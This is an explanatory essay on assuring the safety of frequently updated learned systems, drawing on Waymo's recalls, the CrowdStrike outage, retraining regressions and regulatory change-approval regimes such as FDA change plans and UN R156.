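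A confidence horizon would not have given a warning. Suppose an assessor had counted any entry into a closed lane as a mishap, started with 90% confidence that the cars had no such fault, and assumed steady growth since the public opening. On 10 April 2026, after five months without an entry listed in the recall report, the assessor would have been 94% confident of about seven more months without one. The first listed entry came the next day. This could have been the 6% chance, but more likely the initial 90% was too high, given that Waymo's own engineer had singled out construction.

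Crash counts would not have given a warning either, so a stopping rule based on injury crashes could have let Waymo widen its freeway service throughout October. Under Koopman's approach, Waymo would have reacted sooner, because the first car to enter a closed lane contradicts the claim that the software recognises closures. He welcomed the ban, and WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes him calling the incidents "concerning". Construction workers, who had not signed up to try new features, were most at risk.

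Stopping at every such event could itself cause harm. Waymo's cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to company data reported in CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. If the cars are also much safer on freeways, a suspension could lead to more injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But the 91% figure dates from the public opening of the freeway service, so it doesn't measure how safe that service has been since.

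The public figures don't show whether the June update helped. Thirteen cars entered closed lanes on three days in April and May, and eleven did so from October to 9 November, but we don't know how many closures the cars passed in either period. The entries were also not independent, since the three cars on 5 November drove into the same construction zone.

The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Counting the closures the cars handle correctly would be more useful than counting freeway miles. If the cars encountered about 3,000 different closures in a row without entering one, the 3/n rule would support 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Waymo can collect part of this evidence safely with trained staff behind the wheel.

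## How do frequent software updates alter the choice?

Waymo installed its construction-zone update in 3,871 cars in 13 days in June 2026, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. A carmaker replacing a mechanical part must wait for owners to bring in their cars. If an operator can change a component this quickly, adopting a new one is less risky because mistakes can be corrected sooner. But there is then less time to build a track record for each version before the next one replaces it, and a faulty update can reach every car within days.

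### Harm before repair

Suppose an update gives the fleet's planner a fault that causes one injury crash per million miles. All 4,000 cars have the update and together drive 600,000 miles a day, so

expected crashes from the fault = 0.6 × days until the fault is gone

The fault causes 6 crashes if removing it takes ten days, and 0.6 if removing it takes one day. If each car got new software only at its annual service, the fault would stay in the average car for six months and cause about 110 crashes in total.

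A faulty update can cause crashes from the day it goes out, even before anyone notices the fault. At 0.6 crashes a day, a fault that takes engineers 20 days to recognise and ten to remove causes 18 crashes. Cutting removal to one day still leaves 12.6, so the operator may gain more from better monitoring than from faster downloads.

Frequent updates also make it easier to adopt changes in small steps. A team that releases software only once a year has a strong reason to include every change that is nearly ready, because holding one back delays it by a year. If the team releases every week, it can hold back a doubtful change with only a week's delay.

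### How much one version can prove

A version that the operator replaces after six weeks has driven about 25 million miles. At the incumbent's rate it would have about 50 injury crashes, enough for a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.6 crashes per million miles.

For deaths, 25 million miles is only about a tenth of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. A version with ten times the human death rate would still have a 6% chance of finishing its six weeks without a death.

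Eleven successive versions would cover 275 million miles in 15 months, but adding up their miles assumes they all had the same death rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, expect changes to the learned parts during testing to break this assumption. The one argument they see for pooling the miles as a first approximation is that a separate, non-learned safety system may determine most of the car's overall safety. But new learned parts make different mistakes, and the safety system may not catch those equally well.

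Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that allows for change. They fitted trend models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars, then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. These forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but they don't measure safety, since drivers may take over less often simply because they trust the car more. A company judged by this figure also has a reason to reduce takeovers without making the car safer.

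A record that spans many versions can support a claim about the developer rather than about any one version. The Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* discusses the idea that, after about a billion miles and a number of deaths, the record reflects the company's whole process for changing its software. The invented fleet would take 4.6 years to drive that far and would go through about 40 versions. At the human rate, it would have about 11 deaths. If one of the 40 versions had ten times that rate, the expected total would rise only to about 13, so the record could still look normal.

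The operator could instead freeze the planner for 15 months to give one version a long record. But if each six-week version would have reduced injury crashes by 2%, the freeze would result in about 50 more injury crashes.

### A fault in every unit at once

A faulty update can disable every car at once, whereas brake discs wear out in one car at a time. The best-known recent example involved computers and hand-written software. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running Falcon, its program that watches for attacks, and many of those computers crashed.

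CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis the following month. The new rules belonged to a type that could use 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had worked since March because they accepted anything as the 21st value. One of the new rules checked that value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rules because it was also designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

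The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers by then. Withdrawing it didn't repair them, because a computer that crashes during startup may be unable to download a correction. Staff had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

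Before the failure, CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and a delay leaves computers unprotected. After the failure, it began to release the rules in stages too, with checks before each wider release, and gave customers more control over when to install them.

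Sending the update to 1% of the computers first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them, and an hour would have been long enough to notice the problem. An hour would also be enough to detect an update that immediately stops the fleet's cars. But 40 cars cover only about 250 miles in that time, so detecting a fault that causes rare crashes would still take a much longer pilot.

Rollback must also work when the new software fails. The operator could store the old planner on every car, so that a car can return to it without a download, and should also test the rollback. In the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a new version's behaviour drifted after activation.

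### Releasing early and repairing later

If a repair takes a day, a developer may decide that thorough testing is no longer worth the time. Suppose one in 20 of the fleet's releases contains the fault described above and the team takes ten days to remove it. The average release then causes 0.3 crashes (6 × 0.05). Removing the fault within a day would reduce this to 0.03. But if the team relies on quick repair and lets the fault into half of its releases, the average returns to 0.3.

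The early release may still be reasonable if it brings a large improvement sooner. But an operator who counts the benefit of fast repair must also count any decline in testing. The choice also depends on what the fault does. If a planner stops too far from the kerb, engineers can correct it after a few complaints, but a planner that misses children in the road may kill someone before anyone reports a problem.

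### Ten changes in one release

Developers also have to decide how many changes to put in each release. Ten changes form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and any pair could cause a problem that neither change causes alone. If crashes increase after the release, the cause could be one of the ten changes or one of the 45 pairs.

Engineers can look for the cause of a fault in an update by testing half of the changes at a time. Four rounds are enough to find a single faulty change among up to 16. The method can fail when two changes cause the fault only in combination, because each half may work well if it contains just one of them. Each round takes a few hours if the fault appears in simulation, but could require millions of miles of driving if it appears only as injury crashes.

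Changes released one at a time can still interact. The second can interact with the first, the third with the first two, and so on, which again adds up to 45 pairs. But if trouble starts with the seventh release, the seventh change is probably involved, and removing it should help even if the cause is its interaction with an earlier change.

Small, frequent releases make a fault easier to trace only if the operator notices it before the next few releases go out. If a fault takes 20 days to recognise, any of the last 20 daily releases could have caused it, compared with about three weekly releases. Small releases also delay improvements if each release needs its own tests. If those tests take ten days, the last of ten improvements arrives after 100 days when they are released one at a time, but after ten days when they are released together.

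### Waymo's school-bus fault

Even a single change can interact with software already in the car. In August 2025, Waymo completed a release with a new method for predicting what other road users will do, as it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, which means children may be crossing. The feature had not caused this before the release.

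| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it later links to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send a correction outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the correction in stages |
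| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 cars |

Waymo decided on the correction 38 days after the first known event and had it in every car 18 days later. Its engineers had found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The fault caused no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that five incidents had happened that month after software updates. Some of these cars may not have had the correction yet. But *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (FOX 7 Austin) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every car had it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting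 on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the planner's priorities could not have prevented this mistake. Some of the earlier violations may also have had other causes, because the district had documented 19 incidents by 20 November and Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

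Regulators had trouble keeping up with the updates. On 24 November 2025, a week after the last car had received a fix, Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed or installed a suitable one (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 9 November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

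These cars are hard to compare with human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's schools issued more than 7,000 citations in the same school year, compared with 24 for Waymo. An assistant chief of the district's police objected that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. His objection has some force because all of Waymo's cars use the same software, so a fault that remains after the first citation can lead to many more. But each driver meets few stopped school buses, so most would not be cited twice even if they learned nothing from the first citation.

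Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure. Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would give 95% confidence that the cars commit violations in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Waymo could have reached that confidence within one school semester if the first correction had been enough.

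### Why a small retraining can be a large change

As Yan and colleagues found with photographs, a retrained network can get new cases wrong even if its average error hardly changes. Suppose retraining improves a detector's accuracy from 95% to 96%. The individual cases might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93% | 2% |
| Old version wrong | 3% | 2% |

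Suppose retraining a component corrects errors in 3% of cases but introduces new ones in 2%, raising accuracy from 95% to 96%. The result changes in 5% of cases, and half of the new version's errors are regressions, meaning errors in cases the old version got right. If regressions are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as the errors that retraining corrected, the more accurate version does more harm.

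In a test set of 1,000 cases, a 2% regression rate means 20 regressions, enough for a rough estimate of the total. But if only ten cases involve a pedestrian at night, those ten could easily include no regressions even if the new version is worse at night. This is another reason to score each situation separately.

Besides the training penalty that Yan and colleagues used, developers can reduce regressions by mixing the two networks after training, as *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* proposes. A network's weights are the numbers that it learns, and each weight in the released version is a blend of its old and new values:

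released weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

Setting α = 1 gives the old network, and α = 0 gives the new one. In the paper's experiments, values in between led to fewer regressions while keeping the gain in accuracy. The method requires both versions to have the same design, so it can't help when developers replace a rule-based planner with a learned one.

Staying close to the old version is useful only where the old version worked well. If the old detector often missed people in fog, the developers want the new one to behave differently in fog.

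### When users have learned the old version's faults

An update can also make a person and a machine work less well as a team, a problem Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People who work with a learned system gradually learn when to trust its advice and when to check it. After an update, that knowledge may be out of date.

Suppose, as an extreme case using the figures from the retraining example, that a radiologist has learned to recognise when the old version fails and corrects all of its errors, which were 5% of cases. The new version errs in only 4% of cases, but half of those errors are new. If the radiologist still catches all the familiar errors and none of the new ones, the team's error rate rises from zero to 2%, although the software alone makes fewer errors.

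Bansal and colleagues tested this idea by having people repeatedly decide whether to accept a simulated system's recommendation. Updates that made the system more accurate could still reduce the team's performance if they introduced errors that conflicted with what people had learned. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 93/95, or about 98%, in the example above. When they trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made the updates more compatible but often somewhat less accurate.

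Retraining staff is an alternative to restricting the software, but it may not keep up with a new version every six weeks. The problem also affects driverless cars. Remote assistants learn which of a car's requests for help are usually routine, and an update that changes when the car sends them can make the assistants' habits unsafe. A system that works without people avoids this problem, but then nobody corrects the errors that the radiologist in the example used to catch.

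### Carrying a safety case across retraining

A safety case for a learned component refers to a particular trained model, so retraining can invalidate it. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, explain that current practice would require a complete new assessment after each retraining. If each assessment took three months, a fleet operator could not release a retrained planner every six weeks and would be tempted to skip parts of the assessment.

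Picardi and colleagues propose to redo only the affected parts of a safety case. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a network's layers fixed and retrain the rest. In their process, engineers list the assumptions in the original safety case that could stop being true, then build monitors for them. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, a monitor should raise an alarm when a child speaks.

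When a monitor raises an alarm or developers want to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess which parts of it the change affects, then decide whether to retrain and which evidence to collect again. If the fleet's operator retrained its planner with recordings from another winter, the requirement to stop for pedestrians could stay the same, but the arguments about the training data and test results would need new evidence.

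Some monitors have to work without a correct answer to compare against. If a car's camera reports a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the reading is probably wrong. A growing number of such readings is a warning, as are frequent emergency stops.

The difficult step is deciding what a change has left unaffected. Keeping most layers fixed limits what retraining can alter, but even a small change in the last layers can change the network's output for any input. An engineer who decides too quickly that old test results still apply could miss the regressions described above. A cautious compromise would be to repeat all automatic tests and reuse only the parts that people wrote, such as the requirements and the list of hazards. This saves less time than also reusing test results, but computers can run the tests overnight.

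Restricting where a system operates is sometimes a better response than retraining it. Picardi and colleagues note that developers can restrict operation in this way and change the scope of the safety case to match. Waymo did this after one of its cars drove into a flood.

### Waymo's flooding fault

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

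Waymo restricted all affected cars the same day, changing their maps and weather rules to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later it decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 cars. By the measure used for the invented fleet, the first response took less than a day, but Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

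That speed applies only to the time after 20 April. The recall covers versions from March 2022 onward, so the weakness may have remained through four years of updates. Another empty Waymo car had already had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. If that car had the same problem, restrictions after the first event could have prevented the second.

The restrictions also depended on knowing where floods were likely. On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a passenger said her car got stuck in water three times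 on one trip, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. A rule based on weather reports would also miss a flood from a burst water main.

Waymo then suspended more of its service, with rides stopped in six cities by 25 May (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). It suspended rides again in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Stopping during a severe storm may be sensible even with good software, since many human drivers should stay at home too. But a restriction reduces service and protects only against situations that the fleet operator can recognise in advance.

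### Products that are hard to change

Many safety-critical products don't allow a same-day response. A hip implant can't be updated at all, and updating an implant that contains software carries a risk. In August 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it. Based on earlier updates, about 0.003% of the devices could stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had the update, so the FDA advised patients to discuss it with their doctors first.

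Aircraft software is slow to change because engineers have to verify each change and regulators have to approve it. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, US airlines could not carry passengers on the aircraft from March 2019 until late 2020, while Boeing corrected its software and regulators reviewed the changes. Returning to an earlier version can be much faster if that version already has approval. In November 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data in about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family. Airlines fixed most of them by reinstalling the previous software, and had finished nearly all the work within days.

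Suppose the learned planner for the invented fleet has a 90% chance of averaging 1.8 injury crashes per million miles, slightly below the incumbent's 2, and a 10% chance of averaging 4. The operator can switch the whole fleet now or first spend 30 days on tests that would certainly reveal a bad planner and harm nobody.

| Time until the old planner is back | Expected extra crashes from switching to a bad planner now | Expected crashes from a 30-day delay |
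|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| 30 days | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 44 | 3.2 |

The middle column is the 10% chance of a bad planner multiplied by the extra crashes it would cause. The last column is the 90% chance of a good planner multiplied by the crashes it would have prevented during the tests. If the operator can restore the old planner within a day, testing first leads to more crashes than it prevents. If restoring it takes 30 days, the two are nearly equal, and if it takes a year, the tests are clearly worthwhile. Real tests miss some faults, so they are less valuable than calculated here. Restoring the old planner within a day is realistic only if the operator notices the problem almost immediately.

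A patient may keep an implant for life, which favours long trials, a small first group of patients, and a proven design over a slightly better new one. Slow updates can also prolong the harm from leaving out an improvement. If a fleet operator leaves a better planner out of a weekly release, passengers wait a week for it, whereas they may wait years if an aircraft manufacturer leaves a safety improvement out of a major certified release. The manufacturer's engineers therefore have more reason to put several changes into one release, despite the interactions between them, and to spend more time testing the changes together.

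## Which changes may be made without a new approval?

A regulator approves the version of a product that it examined. If the maker retrains a learned component after sale, patients or passengers depend on a version the regulator has not examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this problem at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, which assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

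The invented fleet could not keep up its six-week releases if every change needed an approval that took months. But if no change needed approval, the operator could replace the planner piece by piece until nothing remained of the version the regulator had approved. The table shows which changes need a new approval under each of the main regimes.

| Field | What needs a new approval | Status in late 2026 |
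|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA authorised it in advance | In force |
| Cars under UN rules | A change that affects something the approval covers | Update rules in force, rules for automated driving not yet |
| Cars in the US | Nothing at federal level | In force |
| Aircraft | Every design change, though makers can often approve minor ones themselves | In force, with guidance on learned components still developing |
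| High-risk AI in the EU | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The rules for which changes need a new approval influence whether a maker prefers many small changes or one large one. They can also let small changes add up to a large one that nobody reviewed, or make approval so burdensome that a worse component stays in service.

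### At least as good as an older system

Many approval rules rely on comparing a new product with an old one. Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must also provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

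French law has a similar rule for metros and trams, and since 2021 for automated road transport. A new system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to comparable existing systems. "Globally" means that fewer accidents of one kind can make up for more of another. The learned planner in the earlier example could pass this test even though it injured someone at every fire scene, because its total crash rate was lower than the incumbent's.

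Proven-in-use rules instead count a component's own service record as evidence of its safety. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, a maker using this evidence for the highest risk class must show with 70% confidence that dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. With no incidents, this takes −ln(0.3) × 1 billion, or about 1.2 billion, hours of operation. A brake controller in a million cars that each drive an hour a day would reach that total in a little over three years. The invented fleet, at 24,000 hours a day, would need 137 years. A change that could affect safety puts the record in doubt, so makers have a reason to leave the component unchanged.

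Equivalence rules have the opposite weakness, because each new product can become the standard for the next. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the predicates of a hip implant that DePuy had recalled in 2010. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. Each device only had to resemble the ones it cited, but the recalled implant was very different from the first device in the chain.

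An old predicate can also set a low standard. The FDA reported in 2018 that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. In 2023 it proposed that makers choose predicates that have performed well and have had no design-related recalls. The proposal was advice, and the law still requires only equivalence.

### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the device's intended use. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep records. Retraining that improves a device's diagnoses may well count as a significant change, so frequent retraining could require repeated submissions.

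The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. A device's maker describes future changes in the plan when it first applies for authorisation, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current edition dates from August 2025.

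The plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the maker lists each change and its expected effect on performance. The maker also states how often updates will occur and whether all devices will receive the same version or each hospital will have its own. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner, and the device must keep its intended use.

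The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker must set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails them because of a flaw in the plan, the maker must record the failure and cannot release that version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, compared with the device before any changes. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This addresses interactions between changes, but only those the maker can foresee.

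A maker who departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. The guidance also covers devices that keep learning in use. As *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out, such a device could drift from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests makers set clear limits on them.

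### Version 2 of a lung scan reader

Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, examines a chest CT scan for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find this disease hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy to tell them apart. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its change plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first major update under the plan.

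Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the decision comes from version 1 alone.

To pass, version 2 had to identify significantly more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear significantly more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). IMVARIA also had to show that neither figure was 10 percentage points or more below version 1's. Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients.

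| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and because the answer is only yes or no, one version was right each time. Version 2 gained six correct answers overall, so it was right on eight of the ten and wrong on two, which are regressions. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The test therefore shows that version 2 is not much worse, but not that it is better.

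The update added new inputs and a new type of network. The FDA could allow this without another review because IMVARIA had specified the change and its tests in advance. A much smaller change that wasn't in the plan might have needed a new submission.

Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The 300 patients were the same ones whose results had supported version 1's authorisation. Reusing them makes the comparison precise and saves years of collecting new cases. But if a company tests many versions on the same patients and keeps the one that performs best, its result may be partly due to chance. The new inputs also did not help in the mildest cases. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, each version identified only 11.8% of those with the disease.

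### Comparing with the last version or the first

A margin of 10 percentage points may be reasonable for one update, but the losses can accumulate over several. If IMVARIA only had to compare each new version with the last, Fibresolve's sensitivity could fall from 41% to 31% and then to 21%. The fixed minimum of 30% rules out the second drop.

Suppose the fleet's regulator allows each new planner to have up to 10% more injury crashes than the one before. In the worst case, eight releases, or about a year of updates, would raise the rate from 2 per million miles to

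2 × 1.1^8 = 4.3

Every release would have passed. If the regulator also compared each release with the original planner, the rate could not exceed 2.2. An honest developer is unlikely to make eight bad releases in a row, but a series of releases, each slightly worse than the last, could go unnoticed because each difference is too small to measure.

The FDA therefore recommends testing a modified device against both the original version and the latest one. When a maker uses a device with a change plan as the predicate for a new device, it has to compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan.

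This baseline can still move. If the modified device later goes through a new 510(k), perhaps for an unrelated change, the cleared version can serve as a predicate. The FDA will look at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to review again whether the earlier changes under the plan were adequate. The original version also becomes a less useful standard as scanners, treatments and patients change.

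### Why few makers use a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794 devices, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Another count, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024 alone. If both counts are right, the FDA authorised only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 together, which seems low for a period that includes the first year after the final guidance. The two counts probably used different lists of devices or different ways of identifying a plan. In both, most AI devices have no plan.

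Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, but could not identify the barriers. One barrier may be that a maker must know years ahead what it will want to change, and design tests for those changes before it has any sales. Many makers may also plan only small changes that need no submission. A low number of plans therefore doesn't show that devices without one never change.

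*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. Some in the industry petitioned the FDA to exempt software that marks suspicious areas on scans from 510(k) review altogether. The FDA refused, which *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets as confirming that the agency prefers change plans.

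The plans are also hard for outsiders to check. Only 72% had public summaries that mentioned all four elements Dabek and colleagues looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates. A hospital may need this information to prepare staff who have learned which mistakes the old version makes.

### Software updates under UN vehicle rules

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a maker needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers later software updates. Under this regulation, the authority audits the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The regulation doesn't specify how well the new software must drive.

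For every update, the maker must record which vehicles will receive it and whether it affects anything that another UN regulation covers, such as steering. If it doesn't, the maker can release it. Otherwise, the maker must inform the authority, which can record a minor revision, extend the existing approval or require a new one. If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

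*UN R156*, as reproduced by Glama, defines an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. An inspector can use this number to check, for instance, whether a car has approved steering software. The number identifies the version but doesn't measure how much the software's behaviour has changed from the original. ISO 24089, a 2023 standard for engineering software updates, covers how companies prepare and deliver updates, not how safe the result must be.

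The manufacturer first judges whether an update is relevant to the approval, which favours small changes. This is difficult to judge for a retrained pedestrian detector, because its average performance can hide new mistakes. Each of twenty such updates could also look irrelevant on its own.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, because some countries require approval before vehicles are sold and others, including the US, don't. The text for countries that approve vehicles in advance will be UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and gave those countries six months to object, so it can't take effect before 2027.

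Under the text for the other countries, makers need a system for managing safety, a safety case, tests in simulation and on real roads, and monitoring after sale. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the US planned to publish a draft for comment, and China described more detailed national rules based on the UN text. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN chose the safety case over a single performance threshold. A safety case suits a technology that changes quickly, but without a threshold, an authority has no fixed number for checking the combined effect of many updates. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning, not final proof that the technology works.

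In May 2026, the UN working group put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the maker's management of data, training, testing and changes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update (GlobalAutoRegs). An authority would judge the organisation more than any one version. Improvements would reach cars sooner, but a well-run organisation can still release a bad version, so regulators would depend more on monitoring after release.

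Older cars are a separate difficulty because a maker that has stopped building a model may have little reason to get approval for new software for it. Proposed amendments described by GlobalAutoRegs would separate software for cars already on the road from software for new ones, let makers extend approvals after production ends, and avoid repeating tests where possible. These changes would make it cheaper to replace an installed component with a better one.

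### Recalls instead of approvals in the US

US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. None of those standards covers how well automated driving software must drive, so the invented fleet's operator could make a change of any size, even replacing its whole planner overnight, without asking NHTSA. Approval costs therefore give it no reason to keep an old planner. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars.

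In the United States, federal control of vehicle changes comes after their release. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. Ordinary improvements need no notice, but they can be hard to distinguish from fixes for safety defects. In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect emergency lights at night. NHTSA, which was already investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall.

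Under this system, many small changes can add up to a new planner without any review. One large change can also be made without review, but it is more likely to cause an increase in crashes that somebody notices.

### Aircraft

An aircraft's approval covers its whole design, including software. Makers have to classify each design change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, strength, reliability or handling. In the EU, a maker with an approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, while the regulator, EASA, has to approve major ones.

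EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers components whose training ends before approval, not those that keep learning in flight. A covered component is a fixed version, and retraining it is a design change like any other. The FAA, the US regulator, likewise distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 roadmap. An authority can examine a learned component before it enters service, but for a learning component it would have to approve how the component changes as well as its current behaviour.

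The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983. It sets out how to manage training data, train and test a model, and build it into an aircraft. Its first edition is likewise for models that are fixed after training. The standard was still a draft in November 2025, when EASA opened a consultation on more detailed AI guidance.

When a model is fixed, the authority knows exactly what it is approving, but this does not settle whether retraining counts as a minor change. Even a small retraining would probably need thorough tests before a maker could call it minor, so makers have a reason to save up improvements for one large update.

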